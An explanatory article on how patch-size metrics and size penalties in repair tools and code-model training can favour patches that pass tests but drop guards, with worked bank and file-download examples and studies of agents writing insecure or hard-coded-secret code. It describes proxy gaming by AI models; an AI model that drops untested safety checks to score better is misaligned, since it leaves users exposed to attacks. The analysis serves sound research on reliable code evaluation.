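# Patch size as a measure of a good fix: how minimising it removes lines needed for correctness or security

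## Patches, tests and the ways size is counted

Patch size is the amount of text a change to a computer program adds and removes. Programmers treat a small patch as a rough sign of a good fix, because a reviewer can read it quickly and it affects little other code. People who build automatic repair tools, or who train language models to write code, sometimes include patch size in the score they optimise. But a patch can also be small because it leaves out lines the program needs. Most programs contain lines that matter only on rare or hostile input, and if no test covers that input, a patch without those lines can still pass.

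A patch is the set of lines that a person or a tool adds to and removes from a program to fix a defect, which is a mistake in the program's text. Programmers usually display a patch as a diff, which puts a minus sign in front of each removed line and a plus sign in front of each added line, with a few unchanged lines around them for context. A diff has no sign for an edited line, so a change to a single character appears as one line removed and one line added.

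This diff belongs to an invented function that takes money out of a bank account:

```diff
 def withdraw(account, amount):
-    if amount <= 0:
-        log("refused", amount)
-        return False
-    if account.balance > amount:
+    if account.balance >= amount:
         account.balance -= amount
         return True
     return False
```

Before the patch, a customer with 100 in the account could not withdraw 100, because the program required the balance to be strictly greater than the amount. The new line also allows a balance equal to the amount, which fixes the defect. But the patch deletes three lines that reject any withdrawal of zero or less. Those lines are a guard, which is code that checks a condition and refuses or corrects unsafe input or state. Without the guard, a customer can "withdraw" minus 50. The balance is greater than minus 50, so the program subtracts minus 50 and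 the account grows by 50.

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct answer, and a test suite is a collection of tests. Suppose the suite for this function has three tests: taking 30 from 100 should leave 70, taking 150 from 100 should fail, and taking 100 from 100 should succeed. The third test fails before the patch, and all three pass after it, but the suite has no test for a negative amount.

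### Plausible, correct, secure

A plausible patch passes every test that decides its acceptance. A correct patch removes the defect and keeps all intended behaviour, including security, whether or not a test covers it. The withdrawal patch is plausible but not correct. Researchers often use a narrower definition of correctness because they need one they can check. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on automatically telling good patches from bad ones, defines a correct patch as one that behaves the same as the fix the developer intended, and calls any other plausible patch "overfitting". This definition works well when the developer's fix is itself correct.

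A secure patch leaves no vulnerability for an attacker to exploit. Strictly speaking, security is part of correctness, since developers don't intend their programs to be open to attack. But it should be judged separately, because a program can do everything its users want and still be vulnerable.

A patch is plausible, by definition, if it passes every test in the suite. It may still be incorrect, because the suite holds a limited number of inputs and the program may receive any number of others. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019), a paper on fixing programs that run on blockchains, states formally that a repair tool working from a test suite T can produce a patch that fails some test t outside T, so somebody still has to examine the patch by hand.

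Tests can also check too little about the inputs they cover. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches of GenProg, an early repair tool that varies a program's code until the tests pass. Many of those patches were for libtiff, an image-file library. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops, with zero meaning success. A program can write a corrupted image and still return zero. GenProg had accepted 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them gave wrong output on the suite's own inputs. Qi and colleagues call such a test a weak proxy. They reserve "plausible" for patches that produce the right output on every input in the suite, which is a stricter standard than passing the test scripts.

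With better scripts, fewer plausible patches are incorrect, but some still are. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects, accepts a patch when the associated tests pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated that 11.0% of the plausible patches there were incorrect. The estimate extrapolates from a sample of patches that one of the researchers examined by hand, so the decimal place is unreliable. Of the 22 incorrect patches in the sample, 11 would have passed every test the developers had written.

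In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review patches by AI agents and concluded that they would reject roughly half of those that passed the tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The result is not a 50% error rate, because maintainers also reject working code for being badly written. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise after criticism.

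Security is even harder to establish with tests, because an ordinary test checks for a right answer, while security often depends on the program refusing to do something. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly, and so passes every test that uses one, but lets a specially crafted archive write files outside the intended folder.

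*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) reports something close to a controlled comparison. Language models wrote programs for network protocols, and one task was to reassemble a message that arrives in fragments. Three programs by Kimi-2.6 sorted the fragments by position and joined them without checking for overlaps, although the protocol notes listed the rule about overlaps. All three passed the full public test suite, but attacks on them succeeded in 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attempts. Under another of the study's conditions, the same model wrote an explicit check that discards a message with overlapping fragments, and attacks succeeded 0, 2 and 0 times out of 9. The overlap check is a guard, like the three lines in the bank example, and the public suite gives the same result with or without it.

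Some security holes don't involve input. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of coding agents, records ten cases in which the agent wrote a secret, such as a password or signing key, into the source code. The login code around the secret was often correct, so a test of the login would pass even though anyone who could read the source could see the secret.

Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks around 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six leading coding agents, telling the agents only what the software should do. They graded the results with two hidden test suites, one that checks ordinary functions and one that replays a known attack. The agents passed the functional suite on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, passed both suites on 25.1%, and the weakest on 16.4%. The tasks call for new code rather than fixes, and Wu and colleagues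 kept only scenarios in which the original vulnerable code passes the functional suite and fails the security one. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) applies the same rule to its 186 tasks. These figures therefore come from places where real programmers have already made mistakes, and we can infer little from them about average code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, reports a smaller gap on another benchmark, BaxBench, where attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that functioned correctly.

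Both groups added security tests, which helps, but each test replays a known attack. Wu and colleagues also point out that a submission that implements nothing passes every security test, because it contains nothing to attack.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal. A passing test suite is a proxy for a correct program, and a small patch is a proxy for a careful fix that a reviewer can follow.

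Goodhart's law holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises it. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) how he came to it at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s the statistical relationships between money and the economy broke down in most developed countries, and almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He made the point in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Sydney, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the first reference to the law.

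A patch's small size is some evidence that the fix is tidy if the programmer only wanted to fix the defect, but much weaker evidence if the patch comes from a system that earns a higher score for every line it saves.

### Four ways to count

Changed lines are lines added plus lines removed. Net lines are lines added minus lines removed, so the figure is negative when the program shrinks. The withdrawal patch replaces one line, which counts as one added and one removed, and deletes a guard of three:

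- changed lines: 1 + 4 = 5
- net lines: 1 − 4 = −3

A second invented patch, from the same bank, changes a function that compares each transfer with a set of fraud rules. The function is thirty lines long and stops the transfer with an error if any rule applies. A test fails because one rule wrongly blocks a legitimate transfer. The patch adds one line at the top of the function, `return`, which tells the computer to leave the function at once. The thirty lines stay in the file but never run. The failing test now passes, along with every other test that sends a legitimate transfer, and the patch is plausible if the suite contains no fraudulent transfer.

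- changed lines: 1 + 0 = 1
- net lines: 1 − 0 = +1

Lines are a coarse unit because changing one character counts as much as rewriting the whole line, and a blank line or a comment counts as much as a guard. Token edit distance is finer. It is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version of a program into another, where a token is a small meaningful unit of code, such as a name, a number, an operator or a bracket. This is Levenshtein distance, which spelling checkers apply to letters. In the withdrawal patch, swapping `>` for `>=` counts as 1 and deleting the guard counts as 13, for a total of 14. The early `return` counts as 1. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, prefer tokens to characters so that long names do not inflate the distance, and they remove comments and formatting before counting.

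None of these numbers means much unless we know how big the fix had to be. The last measure, excess over a reference patch, therefore subtracts the size of a known good fix for the same defect from the size of the patch. The reference patch is often the developers' own repair. Zhu and colleagues made theirs by adding one or two small faults to working programs, so that reversing those changes was the known minimal fix. One of their tasks needs only a one-line correction, which counts as 2 changed lines and 0 net lines. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, deleted 5 lines and inserted 60 to repair the same fault, for 65 changed lines and +55 net. Both versions pass the same five tests, but the model's patch has an excess of 63 changed lines.

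Excess works less well in the other direction. Assume that the right fix for each of the bank's two defects is to replace `>` with `>=` in one line:

| Patch | Changed lines | Net lines | Token edit distance | Excess changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patch | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right fix, guard deleted | 5 | −3 | 14 | 3 |
| Early `return` | 1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |

Which bad patch scores well depends on how size is measured. Counting changed lines ranks the early `return` above the correct fix. Counting net lines favours the patch that deletes the guard, because each deleted line lowers the total. Token edit distance penalises that patch heavily, but it gives the early `return` an excess of zero, the same as the reference patch.

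None of the four measures shows how much a patch changes the program's behaviour. One of the bad patches removes a single refusal. The other disables the bank's entire fraud check, yet it is smaller on every measure except net lines. The measures compare one text with another, but a line's effect depends on the code around it. For example, a single `return` can stop the thirty lines below it from running.

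## Why smaller patches are wanted

A short patch is quick to read and has fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed. The Linux kernel's maintainers publish "stable" releases, which receive little except bug fixes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* limits each patch for these releases to 100 lines, "with context". That count includes the unchanged lines around a change, so the change itself has to be shorter. The patch must also be "obviously correct and tested". According to the same documentation, a review committee then has 48 hours to accept or reject it, and few people could call a patch of several thousand lines obviously correct after two days. Security patches can skip this cycle and come directly from the kernel's security team.

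Google's *Small CLs* gives similar advice to programmers (a CL, or changelist, is one change sent for review). It says 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large, and it allows reviewers to reject a change for its size alone. The number of files also matters. A 200-line change might be fine in one file but would usually be too large if spread across 50. Reviewers often lack the context that the author gained from writing the code.

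Both sets of rules judge a patch by whether it does one self-contained thing, not by its line count. A patch of 40 lines is no more acceptable to the Linux maintainers than one of 60. Google wants related tests in the same change, although they make it longer, and explains that smallness "is not a simplistic function on line count". The withdrawal patch from the bank example fixes a comparison and also removes a guard, so by this standard it is too big, even though it changes only five lines.

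### The simplest repair

A smaller patch also has fewer chances to break working code, since any edit can introduce a fault. *DirectFix* (Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, 2015) presents a tool that looks for the simplest repair, meaning the one that preserves as much as possible of the faulty program's structure.

To repair a program, DirectFix translates it and its tests into one logical formula with two sorts of condition. The hard conditions require the repaired program to give the right output on every test. Each soft condition is met if an expression from the original program stays unchanged. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, must meet every hard condition and then as many soft ones as it can. This kind of problem is called Partial MaxSMT. Where the solver drops an original expression, DirectFix builds a new one from components such as variables and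 operators. The solver chooses the location and the replacement together, so DirectFix doesn't have to guess where the bug is and try candidates there one by one.

In the bank's withdrawal function, the solver must change part of the comparison to make the failing test pass. It can keep everything else, including the guard against negative amounts, because the guard doesn't make any test fail. Deleting the guard would break more soft conditions without helping any test pass. Minimising the change therefore protects untested lines here, as long as they are already in the program and a deletion counts as a change.

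But several repairs can be equally simple. All three tests in the example start with a balance of 100, so a solver allowed to use constants could replace `account.balance` in the comparison with the number 101. That is a single replacement, like swapping `>` for `>=`, and it passes all three tests, but a customer with 20 in the account could then withdraw 100.

Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury evaluated the tool on 98 buggy programs and also compared it with SemFix, an earlier repair tool. Either tool can break behaviour that the tests guiding the repair don't cover, and *DirectFix* reports substantially fewer such regressions for the simpler repairs. This supports the argument, although the two tools may differ in other ways, and the comparison counts only damage that some other test detects. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury note in a later paper, *Angelix*, that most of GenProg's repairs avoid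 the bug by deleting code, which is quite different from preserving structure.

### Over-editing by language models

When language models fix a bug, they often rewrite much of the code around it. Zhu and colleagues call this over-editing, or changing more code than the fix requires. To measure it, they took 400 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public collection of tasks with reference solutions and tests. They put one or two small faults into each solution, such as `<` in place of `<=`, a list index off by one, or an altered or missing guard. They kept a faulty program only if it failed the tests. The functions average about ten lines, and half of the repairs require changing only one token.

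Their measure is the excess edit distance:

- excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here C is the corrupted program, G is the original solution and M is the model's repair. The token edit distance between two versions, divided by the number of tokens in the longer one, is d. Suppose a program has 100 tokens and the right fix replaces one of them. The reference distance is 1/100, or 0.01. If a model makes the same replacement but also adds 100 tokens, its distance is 101/200, or 0.505, and the excess is 0.495.

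To test the measure, three programmers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written them. When a majority had a preference, it judged the patch with the smaller excess easier to review 94.8% of the time and more faithful to the original 96.9% of the time. The programmers were acquaintances of the researchers, but the result is too strong for that to matter much. The researchers did not ask them which patch was safer to run.

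One annotator also examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79 of them. Another 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. A large excess therefore usually, but not always, indicates unnecessary edits.

GPT-5.4's repair of the off-by-one bug, which added 60 lines, is an extreme case. The new lines check the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 models. Among those that passed the tests on all five attempts, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

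Stronger models don't reliably make smaller edits. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.5 solved 82.3% of the tasks with an average excess of 0.299, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.2% with an average excess of 0.075. A model can therefore have a high success rate and still make small patches.

To find out what the extra code did, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair could have several labels:

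| Kind of over-editing | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Broad validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| A new solution in place of a local fix | 63.2% |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Extra features, such as plotting | 23.6% |
| Backup resources or fixed data | 3.2% |

The third row is the best argument for small patches. In about a third of these repairs, the model changed something that other code might rely on, and the tests still passed. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote measurements to a file as a single array, whereas the original code wrote one record per line. Any program that reads the file line by line could stop working. The share is uncertain because five models independently labelled a sample and agreed only moderately on this category.

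A short instruction reduces over-editing. The ordinary prompt ended by asking the model to fix and complete the function, and the preservation prompt added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model configurations on this benchmark, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131. Pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt, rose by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1). The excess fell in all 50 configurations, and Pass@1 rose in 40. Pass@1 may have risen because a model that leaves working code alone has fewer chances to break it.

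Asking more forcefully for small patches brought less benefit. With Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, a three-line budget cut the excess to 0.024, compared with 0.050 for an instruction to locate the bug before fixing it. But the model solved 79.3% of the tasks under the budget and 81.3% under the other instruction, a difference of eight tasks that could be due to chance.

### Training models to leave code alone

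Zhu and colleagues also trained small models to make minimal edits. Their most successful method was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A repair scored −0.2 if it failed the tests and 0.1 minus its excess if it passed.

The resulting 4-billion-parameter model solved 78.2% of tasks with kinds of fault that were absent from its training, with an excess of 0.050. A model trained by the same method but rewarded for correctness alone solved 73.5%, with an excess of 0.189. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate reference repairs, solved 93.2% of tasks with familiar faults but only 45.8% with unfamiliar ones. It also lowered the model's score on a general coding benchmark by 14.9 points, whereas the reinforcement-learning model gained 0.6.

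The gain in correctness didn't carry over to real bugs. On single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real defects in Java projects, the trained model's average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, but its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. A larger model with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In the artificial tasks, patch size and correctness are hard to separate. A model rewarded only for small edits still solved 77.5% of them. Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to how they built the data, since a correct solution there is one with minimal edits.

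*PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model without scoring the size of a patch. It starts with 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs and matches the tokens that appear in both versions. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises mistakes on every token of the corrected program equally. PAFT doubles the penalty for the matched tokens, so the model learns to copy the code that the fix leaves unchanged. The model learns from both the faulty and the corrected programs, and sees the pairs with the smallest changes first.

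With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, an open model, PAFT raised Pass@1 on Defects4J to 10.1%, from 6.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. The average edit distance, which Yang and colleagues count in characters, fell from 93.5 to 80.7. Defects4J contains real bugs, so the improvement is better evidence than a gain on injected faults. But when the researchers quadrupled the loss weight on matched tokens instead of doubling it, Pass@1 dropped to 8.2% and the average distance rose to 106.9. They suspect the model had learned to copy so strongly that it became worse at making the edit.

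Their test of a prompt conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' results. When they asked the untrained model for a fix "with the minimal change", Pass@1 rose from 5.8% to 8.3%, but the average edit distance also rose slightly, from 142.9 to 148.6. This may be partly because DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B is older and much smaller than most of the models Zhu and colleagues tested. The averages also cover only bugs that the model fixed, so a prompt that helps it fix harder bugs can raise the average by adding the longer fixes those bugs need.

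### Which measure reviewers agree with

Yang and colleagues also asked which measure of size best matches human judgement. Three annotators with doctorates in computer science looked at 50 bugs from Defects4J, each with two plausible patches, and chose the more reasonable patch. The first round used random pairs. The second used pairs on which the measure being tested disagreed with at least one other indicator of size. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce, as a range across the three annotators:

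| Measure | Random pairs | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Character edit distance | 0.65 to 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| Share of lines kept from the original | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Changed lines | 0.36 to 0.51 | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Changed tokens | 0.19 to 0.34 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

Counting changed lines, the simplest of these measures, was close to useless on the conflicting pairs, probably because a line is such a coarse unit. Counting changed tokens did no better, but this measure counts the tokens added and removed in a diff, whereas Zhu and colleagues used token edit distance. They found that their measure and a line-based one mostly ranked repairs alike, with a correlation of 0.91. The choice of measure seems to matter mainly when two patches are fairly close in size.

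Yang and colleagues told annotators to assume that both patches passed the tests and to prefer the one that kept the original intent and avoided unnecessary changes. That is close to asking which patch changes less. The study therefore provides a way to measure restraint, but no evidence on whether restraint makes a patch more correct.

### When an added check is excess

Zhu and colleagues treat each program as correct before they inserted the bug, so they count anything a repair adds to the original as unnecessary. They argue that the specification requires none of GPT-5.4's 60 lines, since the long version passes the same five tests as the one-line fix. This follows only if the five tests cover everything the specification requires. Broad validation is the most common label in their list of over-edits, and some of it could be useful. Neither team attacked the patched programs, so their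 figures can't distinguish pointless checks from ones that would stop an attacker.

Often the added check is pointless. The code that calls the function may already have rejected the bad input, or the check may guard against something unrelated to the bug. Yang and colleagues describe a loop over command-line options that stopped when it should have skipped to the next option. The fix changes one word, from `break` to `continue`. A model with ordinary fine-tuning made that change but also added a check for missing or empty text. The patch passed the tests, but a reviewer would have had to work out why the check was there.

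Zhu and colleagues injected 568 faults, 129 of which involved guards for unusual input. The excess measure does not penalise a model for repairing these guards either, because the reference patches include the repairs.

The measure goes wrong when the original program never had the guard it needed. Suppose the bank's withdrawal function had no check for amounts of zero or less, and the tests still included no negative amount. The reference patch replaces `>` with `>=`. A more careful programmer makes the same change and adds the three-line guard. Counting the tokens in the function's body gives:

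- distance of the reference patch: 1/16 = 0.06
- distance of the patch with the guard: 14/29 = 0.48
- excess: 0.42
- reward under the training formula: 0.1 − 0.42 = −0.32

A patch that fails the tests would score −0.2, so the formula ranks the only safe version of the function below a broken one. The same happens to any passing repair whose excess is above 0.3. This function is unusually short. In a function of 110 tokens, the average for the 400 tasks, the same guard would lower the reward from 0.1 to about zero, which is better than failing but still worse than leaving the guard out.

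The formula can also reward an incomplete repair. A patch smaller than the reference has a negative excess, so it scores above 0.1. Among the passing repairs that the supervised model made to unfamiliar faults, 21.3% were smaller than the reference. Many are probably harmless, because some of the injected changes, such as `== None` in place of `is None`, rarely affect what a program does. But a program with two faults may fail its tests because of only one of them, and a model that fixes only that one would score higher than a model that fixes both.

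A diff usually doesn't show whether a guard is needed, because that depends on who can call the function, what they can send it, and whether other code checks the input first. The Linux rules for stable releases suggest a practical test, since they exclude fixes for theoretical problems unless the submitter explains how somebody could exploit the bug. For the withdrawal function, the explanation is that a customer who withdraws minus 50 gains 50. A programmer who can give such an explanation has a good reason to include the guard, and a test that tries a negative amount, as part of the fix.

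## How minimising size removes needed lines

A developer who asks for a small patch wants the smallest one that is correct, but an automatic search can only look for the smallest one that passes the tests. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shortens patches written by language models, and its notation can express this difference. P is the faulty program, p is a patch, and P ⊕ p is the patched program. S is the intended behaviour, T is the test suite, and ⊨ means "satisfies".

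- the developer wants the smallest p for which P ⊕ p ⊨ S
- the search finds the smallest p for which P ⊕ p ⊨ T

Only the search for T can run on a computer, because hardly any project has a complete statement of S.

If the tests are right, every patch that meets the specification S also passes the tests T. The search therefore includes all the correct patches, along with incorrect ones that pass the tests. The smallest patch in this larger group can't be bigger than the smallest correct patch, and if it is smaller, it must be incorrect. A line needed to meet S but not to pass T makes the patch longer without helping any test pass, so minimising size favours leaving it out.

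### An eight-line fix

The function below sends a file from a folder to anyone who asks for it by name. It returns a status code and the file's contents. As on the web, 200 means success, 403 means refusal and 404 means that no such file exists. The fix adds eight lines in four parts:

```diff
 BASE = "/srv/files"

 def download(name):
+    if ".." in name:                              # A
+        return 403, b""                           # A
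     path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
+    real = os.path.realpath(path)                 # B
+    if os.path.commonpath([BASE, real]) != BASE:  # B
+        return 403, b""                           # B
+    if not os.path.isfile(path):                  # C
+        return 404, b""                           # C
+    log.info("download %s", name)                 # D
     with open(path, "rb") as file:
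         return 200, file.read()
```

In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above", so a request for `../secret` asks for a file outside `/srv/files`. Part A refuses any name that contains two dots in a row. Part B works out where the path leads and refuses anything outside the folder. Part C reports a missing file, and part D records the download in a log. The intended behaviour S is to serve files inside the folder, refuse everything outside it, return 404 for missing files and log every download. Assume that no real file has two dots in a row in its name, so A never blocks a legitimate download.

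The suite T has three tests. An ordinary file, `report.pdf`, should come back with 200, `missing.pdf` should give 404, and `../secret` should give 403. There are 16 ways to keep or drop the four parts, and six of them pass:

| Parts kept | Lines | Request for `/etc/passwd` | Download logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 4 | served | no |
| A, C, D | 5 | served | yes |
| B, C | 5 | refused | no |
| B, C, D | 6 | refused | yes |
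| A, B, C | 7 | refused | no |
| A, B, C, D | 8 | refused | yes |

Every line is an addition, so a patch's size is the same whether we count changed lines or net lines. The smallest passing patch is {A, C}, and it is unsafe. Suppose someone requests `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists the user accounts on a Linux machine. The name passes check A because it contains no double dots. The function then joins the name to the base folder with `os.path.join`, which drops the base folder because the name is an absolute path (one that starts with a slash). The resulting path, `/etc/passwd`, passes check C because the file exists, and the function sends the file.

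Some programmers don't expect this rule. One reported it to a Python mailing list as a bug because he thought the function would let him stop thinking about slashes. TJG replied in *Found a bug in the os.path.join function* that the documentation explicitly describes the behaviour.

The smallest correct patch is {B, C, D}, which is only two lines longer than {A, C}. The smallest patch that passes also depends on the tests. If the third test accepted any answer other than 200, and the test machine had no file at `/srv/secret`, C alone would pass, and it is only two lines long.

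The search drops the log line because no test checks the log. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a machine optimises a score that depends on only some of them, and all the attributes compete for a limited resource. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could lower it, spend the freed resource on an attribute that counts, and raise its score. In the patch search, the limited resource is lines of code, and the lowest possible value for logging is no log line at all.

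Path checking is different because it is tested, though with only one input, `../secret`. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Neth that applies here, which is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers scores that leave out an attribute, but not scores that respond to every attribute more crudely than the person does.

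Cross and colleagues analyse how often a score can disagree with the person before optimising it becomes dangerous. If there are finitely many possible outcomes and the person considers none of them perfect, a single disagreement can be enough for the optimiser to end at the worst one. In their example, a machine sets two railway switches. Its score matches the operators' values for three of the four settings but is highest for the fourth, in which the trains crash. This is a worst case, and most disagreements do less harm. In the download example, the tests give the right result for 12 of the 16 patches, but the smallest patch that passes is one of the other four.

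### Delta debugging

Delta debugging is a standard method for automatically shrinking a set of changes. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, use it to find out why a program fails. If yesterday's version worked and today's doesn't, the algorithm searches for a small subset of the changes that still causes the failure. In one case, they split a 178,000-line change to GDB, a debugger, into 8,721 edits, and the algorithm isolated the one responsible after 470 tests. The same algorithm can shrink a patch, as it does in GenProg, by searching for a small subset of the edits that still passes the tests.

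A subset of edits is minimal if no smaller part of it would work. Confirming this by testing alone could take 2ⁿ − 1 tests for n edits, so delta debugging guarantees only 1-minimality, meaning that removing any single edit makes the result fail.

The algorithm splits the set into two pieces and tests each one. If neither works, it makes the pieces smaller and tests each of them, and then tests the whole set with one piece left out. Whenever something works, it continues from there. With the parts of the download fix as elements, in the order A, B, C, D, it goes like this:

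1. {A, B} fails because a missing file gives no 404, and {C, D} fails because nothing refuses `../secret`.
2. Each part alone fails.
3. Leaving out A gives {B, C, D}, which passes, so A goes.
4. Leaving out B or C now fails. Leaving out D gives {B, C}, which passes, so D goes.
5. B and C each fail alone, and the algorithm stops.

The result, {B, C}, refuses `/etc/passwd` only because A comes before B in the list. If B came first, the algorithm would try leaving out B first, succeed, and end with {A, C}, which does not refuse that path. Both results are 1-minimal. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) describes a 1-minimal result as a local optimum.

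Ordinary delta debugging treats the two-line part A and the three-line part B as equals. *WDD* (2024) calls this a limitation and weights each element by its size. This makes sense for shortening an input that crashes a program. For the download patch, though, a method that minimised the number of lines would have to choose {A, C} regardless of the order in which it tried the parts, while ordinary delta debugging might keep B, the better guard.

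The result also depends on the choice of elements. If each element is a single line, the seven-line patch {A, B, C} is already 1-minimal. Removing one line from a guard makes some test fail, because it leaves an `if` with no body, an undefined variable, or a missing file that no longer returns a 404. A search that removes one line at a time would stop with both guards in place. Delta debugging also tries removing several lines together, so it can remove a whole guard and leave a working program.

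Cleve and Zeller give an extreme example of such a reduction. They ran a small program that computes the sum and the product of all the numbers from a to b, with a = 0 and b = 5, so the product was zero. They then used the algorithm to remove every executed statement that wasn't needed to print that product. Only an initial assignment and the final output remained. This result is useful to someone studying that one run, but the reduced program would be wrong for nearly any other input.

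Luo and colleagues trained a language model, RECAP, to shorten patches while preserving the fix. They applied it to patches from four repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. Of 1,300 patches that had passed the tests, 93 (about 7%) failed after shortening. That count includes only the losses that a test detected. Shortening can also remove harmful code, as 121 patches that had failed the tests passed afterwards.

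In another mode, RECAP tests the shortened patch and returns the original if the tests fail. It broke none of the 1,300 in that mode, but this count had to be zero because the same tests are used to accept a patch and to judge it afterwards. {A, C} would also count as a success.

### When a size penalty outweighs a guard

In training, the usual method is to subtract a size penalty from the reward rather than to search for the smallest passing patch outright. The simplest form is:

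- reward = pass − λ × lines

Here "pass" is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and λ (lambda) is the price of a line. Take a passing patch of L lines, k of which form a guard, and let q be the probability that a test fails if the guard is missing. The expected rewards are:

- with the guard: 1 − λL
- without the guard: (1 − q) − λ(L − k)

Removing a guard of k lines changes the expected score by λk − q, where λ is the penalty per line and q is the probability that the tests catch the guard's absence. Removal therefore raises the expected score when λk > q. With λ = 0.02 and k = 3, λk is 0.06, so maximising the score removes every three-line guard whose absence the tests would catch less than 6% of the time.

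For one program with a fixed test suite, q is 1 if the suite catches the guard's removal and 0 if it doesn't. When q is 0, any size penalty above zero favours dropping the guard. A model in training sees many programs and usually can't tell which guards have tests, so for the model q is roughly the share of cases in which removing a guard makes a test fail.

With λ = 0.02, the rewards in the download example are 0.92 for {A, C}, 0.90 for {B, C}, 0.88 for the smallest correct patch and 0.84 for all eight lines. A fourth test that requests `/etc/passwd` would lower the reward for {A, C} to −0.08. The patch with the highest reward would then be {B, C}, which is safe but still has no log.

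A longer guard needs better tests to survive. At the same λ, a ten-line guard is removed unless q is at least 20%, although it may well be more careful than a shorter one. Tests are also unlikely to cover rare conditions by chance. If each test independently has a one in a thousand chance of needing the guard, it takes 62 tests to bring q above 6%. The inequality also has no term for damage, so a guard against a misspelt file name counts the same as one against the theft of every file on the server if the tests are equally likely to miss both.

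Some rewards subtract a size penalty only when a patch passes. This slightly increases the incentive to remove a guard, because a patch that fails without it avoids the penalty. For a three-line guard in an eight-line patch, the chance that removing the guard causes a failure must exceed 6.7%, rather than 6%, for keeping it to earn more reward.

The incentive to drop a guard depends on its score penalty relative to the gap between passing and failing. Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, that gap is 0.3, and a three-line guard that the reference patch lacks lowers the score by about 0.1 in a function of average length. Dropping it raises the expected score if q is below about one third, a much higher threshold than 6%.

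*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious reward. The model makes several attempts at each bug. A failing patch scores 0. A passing patch scores 1, minus a penalty for its size if enough of the attempts pass. This reduces the risk that the model learns to save lines by leaving hard bugs unfixed. It doesn't protect an untested guard, because patches pass with or without the guard.

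The penalty in *QiMeng-PRepair* depends on how many standard deviations a patch's size is above or below the mean for passing patches to the same bug. Suppose half of these patches are {A, C}, with four lines, and half are {B, C}, with five. The shorter patches are one standard deviation below the mean and get a penalty of 0.27β, while the longer ones are one above and get 0.73β, where β sets the overall strength. The penalties would be the same if the patches had 4 and 40 lines, so saving one line can reduce the penalty as much as saving 36.

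A related effect can make the value of λ irrelevant. GRPO, a common training method, standardises the whole reward within each group of attempts. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PreciseCoder* that if all the attempts pass, the pass term cancels out, leaving only the other term, whatever its weight. Their own reward adds something other than size, but the arithmetic is the same. With λ = 0.02, {A, C} and {B, C} score 0.92 and 0.90. With λ = 0.0002, they score 0.9992 and 0.9990. If the group contains equal numbers of each, standardising turns both pairs into +1 and −1. Lowering λ to protect guards may therefore have no effect on the bugs a model always solves.

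### Four ways to lose protection

The patch {A, C} leaves a guard out of the fix. This improves its score on every measure of size, because a missing line adds nothing to any of them.

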